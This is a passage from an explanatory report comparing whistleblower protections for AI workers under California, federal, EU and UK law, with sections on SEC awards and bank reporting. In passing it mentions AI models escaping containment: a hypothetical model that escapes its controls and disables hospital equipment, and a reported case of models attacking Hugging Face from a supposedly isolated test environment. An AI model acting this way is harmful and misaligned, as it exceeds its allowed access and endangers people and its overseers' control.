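Lawyers disagree about whether employees can recover damages under SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, objects that the law does not explicitly let employees recover lost income or compensation for distress. The Institute for Law & AI assumes that they can. SB 53 provides for lawsuits and legal fees and preserves other remedies, so a court would probably allow damages, but employers could use the omission to argue against them. The law also protects reports of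 violations, not only reports of catastrophic risk as the Bloomberg article says.

Tofigh Law's *Section § 1101* quotes the state's fine as up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money goes to the employee. The fine may not apply to every case, because it appears in section 1102.5 and refers to violations of "this section". An employee punished for reporting only a danger, for example, would sue under SB 53's separate provision.

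### Is SB 53 too narrow?

The Institute for Law & AI objects most strongly to the threshold. A covered employee who expects a model to kill 49 people has no protection for saying so unless the danger also breaks a law, could seriously injure enough other people to bring the total above 50, or could destroy over $1 billion in property. Few evaluators can predict casualties that precisely. Other states' laws protecting people who report dangers have no comparable number, and New York's can protect a warning about significant harm to one person.

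The law covers only listed kinds of incident, which excludes some very large harms. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out does not qualify, however many people it hurts. LawAI gives the example of a model that offers excellent guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. That guidance falls outside the list because the explosives are not chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hundreds of deaths through separate accidents might not count either, because the law requires a single incident.

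Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous behaviour before release. An early draft of SB 53 protected contractors and all employees, but set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final version lowered the threshold to more than 50, but excluded contractors and covered only some employees.

Supporters of a narrow law have some good arguments. The employees it covers are probably the people best able to judge a catastrophic risk, so officials should get better-informed reports. LawAI shares Bullock and Arnold's concern that a looser law could help competitors obtain technical secrets, and adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help others copy it.

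These arguments do not justify all of SB 53's limits. Concern about secrets is a reason to restrict who may receive a report, which SB 53 already does by excluding journalists and competitors. That concern does not justify giving a contractor less protection than an employee when both write to the attorney general. A casualty threshold is also a poor way to screen out weak reports, because someone can have excellent evidence of a danger to 30 people and almost none of a danger to 3,000. The reasonable cause requirement addresses weak evidence directly.

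The best defence of SB 53's narrow whistleblower provisions is that a wider law might not have passed. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. LawAI thought that SB 53's sponsors had clearly drafted the provisions to avoid controversy, and some prominent opponents of SB 1047 approved of the new bill.

Even if the law protects a report, the government may not act on it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

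### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley and five co-sponsors from both parties, would protect workers in every state. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, so a hospital that uses AI would have the same duties as a company that builds it. These workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress or someone inside the company with power to act. Because the bill covers internal reports, workers would not lose protection, as Somers did, for reporting only inside the company.

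The bill protects reports on three subjects:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security; and
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI.

The person only needs to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. The bill requires no minimum number of deaths, which is its main advantage over SB 53.

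Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that these words would require a whistleblower to show both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The reasonable-belief standard partly answers this objection, since the whistleblower would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. But the wording creates a serious problem for early warnings. If an evaluator tells a manager about a danger on Monday and the company dismisses the evaluator on Tuesday, the company can say that it had not yet failed to respond when the evaluator gave the warning.

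The bill also does not cover violations of state law. To be protected, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would need to show that it also violated federal law or involved an unaddressed danger. Congress could close much of this gap by replacing state rules with federal ones. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package of House bills that would do this to the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

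An employee who won could get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. It is uncertain whether back pay includes equity, and the difference is large for AI staff. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. For an engineer who earns that median, receives half of it in equity, and is out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $557,000 if only cash counts, which equals the total pay they lost, or about $1.1 million if equity counts too.

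The bill does not mention visas, and it has no equivalent of SB 53's provision for quick court orders. It allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but the person must first complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days for a decision. Those complaints follow the aviation statute's procedure, apparently including its 90-day deadline, so someone who relied on the six-year limit could lose the claim within months.

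Employees could not sign away their rights under the bill, and employers could not require them to go through private arbitration first. This would make many NDAs unenforceable against people who report, but companies could still use them. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban, like the one in SEC Rule 21F-17, on agreements that discourage reporting, because an employee who believes an invalid NDA is binding may never report. SB 53 already bars frontier developers from adopting contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures.

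Trade secrets could also be a problem, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" and the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law. A company might argue that an evaluator acted unlawfully by giving an agency trade secrets about a dangerous but lawful model. Congress could prevent this by extending the immunity to every report the bill protects.

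### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill went to the Senate's health and labour committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 whistleblower and AI groups sent the committee's chairman a letter supporting the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senators propose hundreds of such amendments each year and adopt only some.

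In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill itself by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is fast, but a single senator can stop it by objecting, as KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) explains. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending in early November. It appears not to have become law by early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

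### Two people and three reports

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer with offices in California and New York has an employee who evaluates models and investigates incidents. It has also hired a freelance tester to attack a model before release. Each warns a manager without result, then writes confidentially to the state's attorney general, or to a federal agency if the federal bill has become law. The company then fires the employee and ends the tester's contract.

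They might have reported any of the following, with written evidence:

- **An unreported incident.** A model escaped its controls and disabled hospital equipment, injuring two patients. The company fixed the fault but never told the state.
- **A danger to 30 people.** Tests suggest that a model running a chemical plant without supervision could release gas and kill 30 people. The company plans to use it anyway.
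- **A 5% chance of catastrophe.** Careful tests suggest a 5% chance that a model will give someone expert help with a biological weapon that kills thousands. The company plans to release it without further safeguards.

| Report | California: employee | California: tester | New York: both | Federal bill: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported incident | Protected | Not protected | Protected from 2027, doubtful before | Probably not protected |
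| Danger to 30 people | Not protected | Not protected | Very likely protected | Probably protected |
| 5% chance of catastrophe | Probably protected | Not protected | Probably protected | Probably protected |

California's protection is strongest for the incident because SB 53 made it illegal for the company not to report it. Any other employee of the company could also report that violation. The federal bill's protection is weakest for the incident because the company broke a state rule and had already dealt with the danger. If the company had left the fault in place, the federal bill would probably protect both people, and so would New York's law, even before 2027.

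The danger to 30 people falls short of California's threshold. The employee could still be protected if another 21 people faced serious injury in the same release, or if running the plant this way broke some other law. In New York and under the federal bill, the question would instead be whether the danger was substantial and specific, which is fairly easy to show with a named plant, a known gas and a test result.

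The 5% chance depends more on the evidence, and a judge who distrusted the tests could reject the claim under any of the three laws. In California, an employee with no responsibility for safety incidents would have no protection for this report.

The tester in California might argue that the company had misclassified them as a contractor. The state's labour law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. Testing models is close to the centre of an AI developer's business, but the law has many exceptions for independent professionals. The tester would have to win that argument before a court considered the warning.

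If the tester instead works for an outside evaluation firm, Gitau and colleagues think the federal bill would probably not protect the tester against the AI developer, because the developer does not employ or pay the tester. The developer could respond to a report by ending the firm's access to its models, which might leave the firm with no work for the tester. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

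## European and British whistleblower law, and protection for going public

The freelance tester who would have no protection in California would probably be protected in the European Union for reporting a breach of EU law. European law covers more kinds of worker than most American statutes do, and it sometimes protects people who take a warning to the press.

### Whom the EU Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It protects people who learn of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees and suppliers' staff. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who discover a breach during recruitment. Colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report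 are protected too.

The report must concern a breach of EU law in a listed field, such as product safety, transport or data protection. Conduct that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose can also count as a breach. The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The Directive does not cover warnings about dangers that involve no breach of EU law, although member states may choose to protect them.

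Under the Directive, whistleblowers can report to their employer or go straight to a public authority. Organisations with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. Governments have to encourage people to report internally first, but only where the employer could fix the problem and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation. Paul Somers lost his American claim because he had told only his managers, which would not have disqualified him from protection under the Directive.

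Going public is harder. The Directive protects it in three situations:

- The person reported to an authority, which took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases.
- The person reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- The person reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or has little chance of working, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

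An employee whose managers ignore a warning must therefore usually report to an authority before going to a journalist. The second situation could cover an evaluator who learns that a company is about to publish the weights of a model that gives usable help with biological weapons, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. But Koivula and Koch, in a guide published by the Future of Life Institute, warn that countries have implemented the rules on public disclosure differently and often treat it as a last resort.

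### Proof and immunity

A whistleblower who goes to court must show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds for its action. Even the more generous American statutes, such as the aviation law, first require evidence that the report contributed to the punishment, though they then hold the employer to a stricter standard of proof.

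The Directive's immunity is much broader than its American counterpart, which covers only trade secret law. A person who reasonably believes that a disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for making it, whether the company sues for defamation, breach of secrecy, copyright infringement or disclosure of trade secrets. Neither an NDA nor an arbitration clause signed before the dispute can remove this protection.

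The immunity also covers how the person got the information, unless getting it was a crime in itself. An engineer who copies a test report against company policy would normally be protected, but one who hacks into a colleague's account could face prosecution. The Directive leaves in place the laws on classified information, legal and medical privilege, judges' deliberations and criminal procedure, so the memo to the company's lawyer in the power grid example would stay confidential. People who knowingly report false information face penalties.

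How well this works depends on national law. Every member state had adopted legislation by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, but the European Commission found in 2024 that several countries' laws fell short, including on protection from retaliation. In March 2025 the EU's highest court ordered five countries, including Germany, to pay penalties for missing the deadline to adopt their laws.

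### Reporting breaches of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026 the Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. This helps people who want to report a danger, because some dangers are breaches of the Act. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The evaluator who found a 5% chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon could therefore report that the company has failed to reduce that risk as the Act requires, and California's casualty threshold would not apply.

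Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the law protects warnings about a model that a company uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a model can cause harm before it is released. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, OpenAI's models, including one it had not released to the public, attacked Hugging Face while the company was testing them in what it thought was an isolated environment.

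### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. The Commission says people with a professional connection to a provider can use it to send the Office reports and documents anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer questions through a secure inbox. The Office's two other complaint routes require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

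According to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office should confirm receipt within seven working days, say within 14 working days whether it can handle the case, and report on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A company can easily finish testing a model and release it in less time than that.

The tool accepts a wider range of reports than the Directive protects. The Office also invites reports about activities that could endanger health or public trust, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*. Someone who sends such a report may have no legal protection if it concerns no breach of EU law, and would depend on the Office to keep their identity secret. Three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information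 with third parties, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The Initiative gave some advice on the tool's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

The Commission does not appear to have published how many people have used the tool. The Office may also struggle to follow up complicated reports, since its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It did start work quickly, sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Nothing published so far links them to a whistleblower.

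A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too. It offers confidentiality, staff who specialise in AI, and a regulator with power over any company that sells its models in Europe. It offers no reward, and the Directive protects the researcher from retaliation only if EU law governs the working relationship, as it would under an EU employment contract. AIWI suggests that some Americans could get SEC whistleblower protection through a separate procedure if their information shows that the company misled shareholders.

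American staff face another risk when they report to EU regulators. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, which probably does not include EU officials, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators either. An employee in California who sends the AI Office a confidential test report is therefore relying mainly on anonymity, which offers little protection if only five people had the report.

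### Britain's graded tests

Britain has protected whistleblowers since the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act matters for AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. It covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not job applicants or the genuinely self-employed.

A worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, a danger to someone's health or safety, damage to the environment, or an attempt to conceal one of these. The danger does not have to break any law, which makes the Act more useful than the EU Directive for many safety warnings. The further the warning travels from the employer, the more the worker has to show:

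| Recipient | Further conditions |
|---|---|
| Employer | None |
| Regulator on an official list | The worker reasonably believes that the matter is within the regulator's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Press or anyone else | The worker reasonably believes the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain and behaves reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker must also have already told the employer or a listed regulator, have reasonably feared punishment for doing so, or have reasonably feared a cover-up when no regulator was listed |
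| Press or anyone else, if the matter is exceptionally serious | The same tests of truth, gain and reasonableness, but no need for an earlier report, a fear of punishment or a fear of a cover-up |

A contract cannot prevent a protected disclosure. The Act does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

In 2025 the official list included the data protection and communications regulators but not the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A DeepMind employee who took test results to the institute would therefore probably have had to meet the stricter conditions for going to the press, even though the institute might understand the results better than any listed regulator.

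The Act protects a warning that a danger is "likely", so it might not protect an evaluator who estimates a 5% chance of catastrophe. In *Kraus v. Penna* (2003), which concerned a likely breach of a legal obligation, a tribunal interpreted "likely" as "more probable than not". The evaluator could argue that a 5% chance of mass death already endangers people, even if the deaths are unlikely. That seems the better reading, but no AI case appears to have tested it.

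The Employment Rights Act 2025 made explicit that reports of sexual harassment can qualify for whistleblower protection, with effect from April 2026. It also would extend the time limit for most employment claims from three months to six, a change the government planned for October 2026 at the earliest. The Act did not change the conditions for telling the press. Campaigners have long wanted an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but none of the bills to create one appears to have passed.

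### The balancing test in *Halet v. Luxembourg*

Whistleblowers in Britain, the EU and other European countries can also rely on the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading case concerns Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accounting firm PwC in Luxembourg. In 2012 he gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns, that showed how multinational companies arranged their taxes there. Luxembourg's courts convicted him and fined him €1,000. In February 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled by 12 votes to 5 that the conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

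The Court weighs six things:

- whether the person had another effective way to report;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- how strong the public interest in the information was;
- how much harm the disclosure did; and
- how severe the punishment was.

PwC's work for its clients was legal, so reporting it internally would have achieved little. The Court accepted that the public can have an interest in lawful but reprehensible conduct, and even in conduct that only raises a serious public debate, though this interest is usually weaker the further the conduct is from illegality. It recognised that the leak harmed PwC and its clients, but gave more weight to the public debate on corporate tax.

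This reasoning suits warnings about dangerous but lawful AI models better than the Directive does. However, it is much less predictable. An employee has to guess how judges will weigh six factors and may wait a long time for the answer, as Halet did for more than ten years.

### Telling the press in the United States

Most American whistleblower statutes for private-sector employees do not protect disclosures to journalists. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors told a Seattle newspaper about weak controls on the company's financial reporting, and Boeing fired them. The Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them because it covers reports to federal agencies, members of Congress and supervisors, but not to the media. The constitutional right to free speech did not protect them either, because it restrains the government, not private employers. Connecticut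 is unusual in extending a version of that right to private-sector employees.

US labour law gives limited protection to workers who go public. The National Labor Relations Act lets most private employees act together to improve their working conditions, which can include talking to the press. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it mostly protects complaints about work, not warnings about public safety. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), nursing home staff had called a state hotline about excessive heat. The National Labor Relations Board decided that the Act did not protect the call, because the staff were worried about the patients, not their own conditions. By the same logic, engineers who jointly told a newspaper that exhaustion was causing them to miss safety problems would have a better claim than engineers who said only that the model was dangerous.

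Reporters' privilege protects journalists who refuse to name their sources. Most US states recognise it in some form, though the US Supreme Court refused in 1972 to let reporters use the First Amendment to avoid testifying before a grand jury. California's version is strong, and in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006) a state appeals court stopped Apple from forcing websites to reveal who had leaked its plans for a product. But the privilege does not stop a company from searching its own systems or questioning its staff, as OpenAI did before the dismissals of October 2026, and it does not make dismissing the source unlawful.

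### The "Right to Warn" letter

The 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024 wanted AI companies to promise what American law did not require. Six of them signed anonymously. Another was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreements had helped to expose them, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. They made four requests, which companies and governments have met only in part:

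| Request to AI companies | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not forbid or punish criticism about risks | OpenAI has dropped its standard non-disparagement terms, but no general American law forbids them |
| Provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel and reports to directors, but no route to an independent body |
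| Let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, while protecting trade secrets | Depends on the company |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | The EU and Britain protect some such disclosures, and most American law does not |

The fourth request was the most controversial because it would let an employee decide that the other routes had failed and then publish confidential information. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily, and said that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should raise concerns through it first.

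### The resignations of Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, posted on X that he was resigning. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He considered their safety work inadequate but did not accuse them of faking it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. The post received more than 150 million views, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*.

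Coxon published no documents or test results. The most informative disclosure came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not resigning. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligent AI safe. No American whistleblower statute clearly protected that public statement, so he depended on Anthropic to tolerate it.

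David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, explained in The Atlantic on 3 October why he had resigned. He wrote that OpenAI relied on releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards when problems emerged, and that advanced AI needed precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He asked AI companies to use safety expertise from other industries, and not to build much more capable systems until scientists could show that they would behave safely when unobserved, as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports. His essay was a judgement on the company's culture and did not identify a particular model that OpenAI should have withheld.

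OpenAI responded that it paused training or held back models when necessary, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, he published an essay calling for slower progress and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The other two parts of his plan, common limits among companies in democracies and agreements with authoritarian governments, depended on other people. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) therefore objected that Anthropic had agreed to let outsiders watch it but not to slow down alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei revealed a training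 delay in a second essay, published in late November.

Coxon's warning drew a broader response in Congress than earlier warnings had, including from lawmakers who had rarely taken part in debates on AI, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and one House Republican asked for a special session on AI.

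It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei did not mention him in his first essay, and gave the speed of AI progress and the Hugging Face attack as his reasons. California's governor signed a bill on AI auditors the day after the resignation, but the legislature had already passed it. Senators Thune and Klobuchar were already writing their AI safety bill. Coxon probably made it harder for companies and politicians to say nothing, while the attack gave them something specific to investigate. Robinson's resignation has had no clear effect of its own so far.

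### Can a public warning be dangerous?

The main argument against protecting public disclosure is that a warning can spread the danger it describes. An evaluator who shows that a model can help make a pathogen might publish the instructions that worked. Details of a security flaw could help someone steal the model. A regulator can keep such information secret, but no one can once a newspaper has published it. The employee may also be wrong, perhaps because another team has added a safeguard they don't know about.

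These are good reasons to withhold technical details, but weaker reasons to forbid public warnings altogether. Coxon and Robinson reached a huge audience without publishing any instructions. European law can also separate the warning from the details. The Directive's immunity covers only information that the person reasonably believes is necessary to reveal the breach, and working instructions almost never are. British tribunals ask whether the disclosure was reasonable, and *Halet* requires judges to weigh the harm the disclosure caused.

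A warning without details is difficult to check. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a letter that said "the world is in peril", but he did not say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Outsiders can do more with a specific document. Wiblin describes how a leaked draft of a federal AI bill, which Anthropic had been circulating privately, let critics attack the clauses that would override state safety laws. Anthropic then said it would rewrite them. The draft contained nothing that could help anyone build a weapon, and the same is true of many documents that companies keep confidential.

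When evidence is dangerous to publish, someone outside the company can examine it privately and publish a conclusion. Anthropic's arrangement for outside evaluators is meant to work this way. According to Infobae, Anthropic can remove sensitive information from the evaluators' reports but cannot remove findings merely for being unfavourable. The evaluators depend on the company for access, so employees also need another place to report a problem if that access ends or the evaluators miss it.

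## Financial regulators: paid tips, secret reports and bank supervision

Employees of American banks and listed companies can already take warnings to regulators, and the government may pay them for it. Banks must also report suspicious customers, and government examiners inspect the banks. Regulators learn a great deal this way, but the law keeps most of it from depositors, investors and the public.

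### From an anonymous tip to an award

Congress created the SEC's award programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The agency pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to, or contributes significantly to, a case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10 to 30% of the money the agency collects in the case.

Someone who wants to stay anonymous and still claim an award must hire a lawyer to file the tip, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The whistleblower gives the lawyer a copy signed under penalty of perjury. SEC staff read each tip and send the promising ones to investigators. After that the whistleblower may hear nothing for years, because the agency generally does not say whether it is investigating.

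If the case ends in sanctions above $1 million, the SEC posts a notice on its website, and the whistleblower has 90 days to claim an award. Staff recommend an award or a refusal, the whistleblower can object, and the commissioners decide. The whistleblower can appeal a refusal to a federal court, but not the size of an award within the legal range. The SEC must learn who the whistleblower is before it pays.

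Employees who report to their company first can still claim an SEC award. If they also report to the SEC within 120 days, it treats the tip as if it had arrived on the day of the internal report. But Dodd-Frank's stronger protection against retaliation covers them only if they went to the SEC before the company retaliated. Paul Somers lost his Dodd-Frank claim at the Supreme Court in 2018 because he had reported only internally before he was fired.

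Outsiders learn little about the tips the SEC receives. Schwartz and Walker (2012), in *SEC Makes Its First Award Under the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program*, found it striking that the agency revealed virtually nothing about the whistleblower or the case. The SEC wanted to protect the whistleblower's identity, though a court can still order it disclosed. The public can read the SEC's cases against companies, but usually cannot tell which began with an insider.

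### How much a whistleblower receives

In June 2026 the SEC awarded one whistleblower $19.95 million for a tip about market manipulation. The whistleblower's lawyers, Silver Law Group (2026), put the settlement at more than $75 million. If the SEC collected exactly $75 million, the award was 26.6% of that amount, and the SEC could have paid between 10% ($7.5 million) and 30% ($22.5 million). For awards of up to $5 million, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, unless the whistleblower took part in the misconduct, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system. For larger awards, the percentage depends mainly on how useful the whistleblower's information and help were.

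The percentage applies to money collected, which can be far less than a court orders. In the programme's first case, a court ordered more than $1 million in sanctions, but the SEC had collected only about $150,000, so 30% came to roughly $45,000. The whistleblower could have received up to $300,000 if the SEC had collected the rest, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Announces First Award in Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Program*. In 2025 the agency approved an award for someone who had identified key witnesses and documents, but paid nothing because it had not collected any money.

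### Better detection or more weak claims?

In the year to September 2026, the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 whistleblowers. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion across all its cases and returned about $731 million to harmed investors, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The last two totals include cases that did not rely on whistleblowers, so they do not measure the effect of tips.

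The number of tips is also misleading because two people sent more than half of them in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*. The table combines Mondaq's figures with those in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

| Year to September | Tips | Tips from the same two people | Awards | SEC enforcement actions |
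|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About $600 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | $255 million | 583 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | Over $60 million | 456 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | No figure yet | Over $158 million | 348 |

Excluding tips from those two people, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024 and about 15,000 in 2025. Awards attract weak claims. In 2025 the SEC refused awards to 275 people and paid 48, and it barred five claimants for repeatedly filing frivolous claims. But a refusal often means only that investigators did not use the tip in that case. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers now say AI is causing a surge of tips. Some of these may be long and fluent but worthless.

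There is decent evidence that rewards also reduce fraud. In a 2022 paper, the accounting researchers Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that Dodd-Frank newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies already covered by state reward laws. They estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22% in the newly exposed group. The estimate depends on how well their measures capture fraud that stays hidden, but it fits what Dyck and colleagues found about rewards in health care.

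A reward also depends on the agency bringing a case. The SEC brought fewer than half as many enforcement actions in 2026 as in 2023. Less than 7% of its stand-alone actions were against public companies and their subsidiaries, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). An employee of a large company may therefore have poor odds of being paid, even with excellent evidence.

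### When an AI danger is also a deception

The SEC can't act against a company just for selling a dangerous product, but it can act if the company misleads investors about the danger. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over its statements about the 737 MAX. After the first crash, Boeing told the public that the aircraft was as safe as any that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified a safety problem in the aircraft's flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges. A whistleblower whose tip led to a case of that size could receive $20 million to $60 million.

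Suppose an AI company that is raising money tells investors that outside experts test every model for help with biological weapons. An evaluator knows that the company skipped these tests on its latest model. The evaluator can report a possible fraud, because the statement is specific and false, and a reasonable investor would probably care about it. The company does not have to be listed on a stock exchange. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private company, with deceiving investors about its blood tests.

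If the company had said nothing about testing, the evaluator would have a much weaker case. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence violates the SEC's main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Companies selling shares to the public have additional duties to disclose risks. Courts also tend to treat a boast such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to deceive anyone. A company that frankly tells investors its model could cause a catastrophe has not misled them, however dangerous the model is.

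The evaluator's job could also disqualify them from the award. The SEC generally does not pay people whose main work is compliance or internal audit, with exceptions for cases such as preventing substantial harm to investors. Testing a model is probably not compliance work, but checking whether the company followed its safety framework might be.

The SEC pays whistleblowers nothing in cases below the $1 million threshold. In 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The SEC can punish a company, often years later, for what it told investors, but it cannot order the company to withdraw an unsafe model.

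### Suspicious activity reports

A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction involves criminal money or has no lawful purpose. The threshold has long been $5,000 in most cases. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, normally within 30 days after the bank spots the problem. If a café owner deposits $9,500 in cash every day, apparently to stay below the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash deposits, the bank reports the pattern. It can keep the account open but must not tell the owner about the report.

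A customer who finds out about a report generally cannot sue the bank over it, whether for defamation, breach of contract or invasion of privacy. Federal appeals courts in New York and Boston have held that the bank does not need to prove it acted in good faith, but the federal appeals court in Atlanta requires at least a good-faith suspicion.

Bank employees and officials who deliberately reveal a report, or even that one exists, can go to prison. The secrecy does not extend to the underlying facts, as with attorney-client privilege, so someone suing the bank can obtain the account records behind a report in discovery but not the report itself.

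Most of what the public knows about these reports comes from an illegal leak by Natalie Edwards, a FinCEN official who gave more than 2,000 of them to BuzzFeed News. In 2020 BuzzFeed and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists used the reports to trace over $2 trillion in suspicious transactions, and showed that large banks had kept moving money for customers they had reported. Edwards considered herself a whistleblower, but a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

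Banks face penalties for failing to report and almost none for reporting too much, so they file many reports, about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that investigators followed up with the bank on about 4% of reports. That figure probably understates how useful the reports are, since investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

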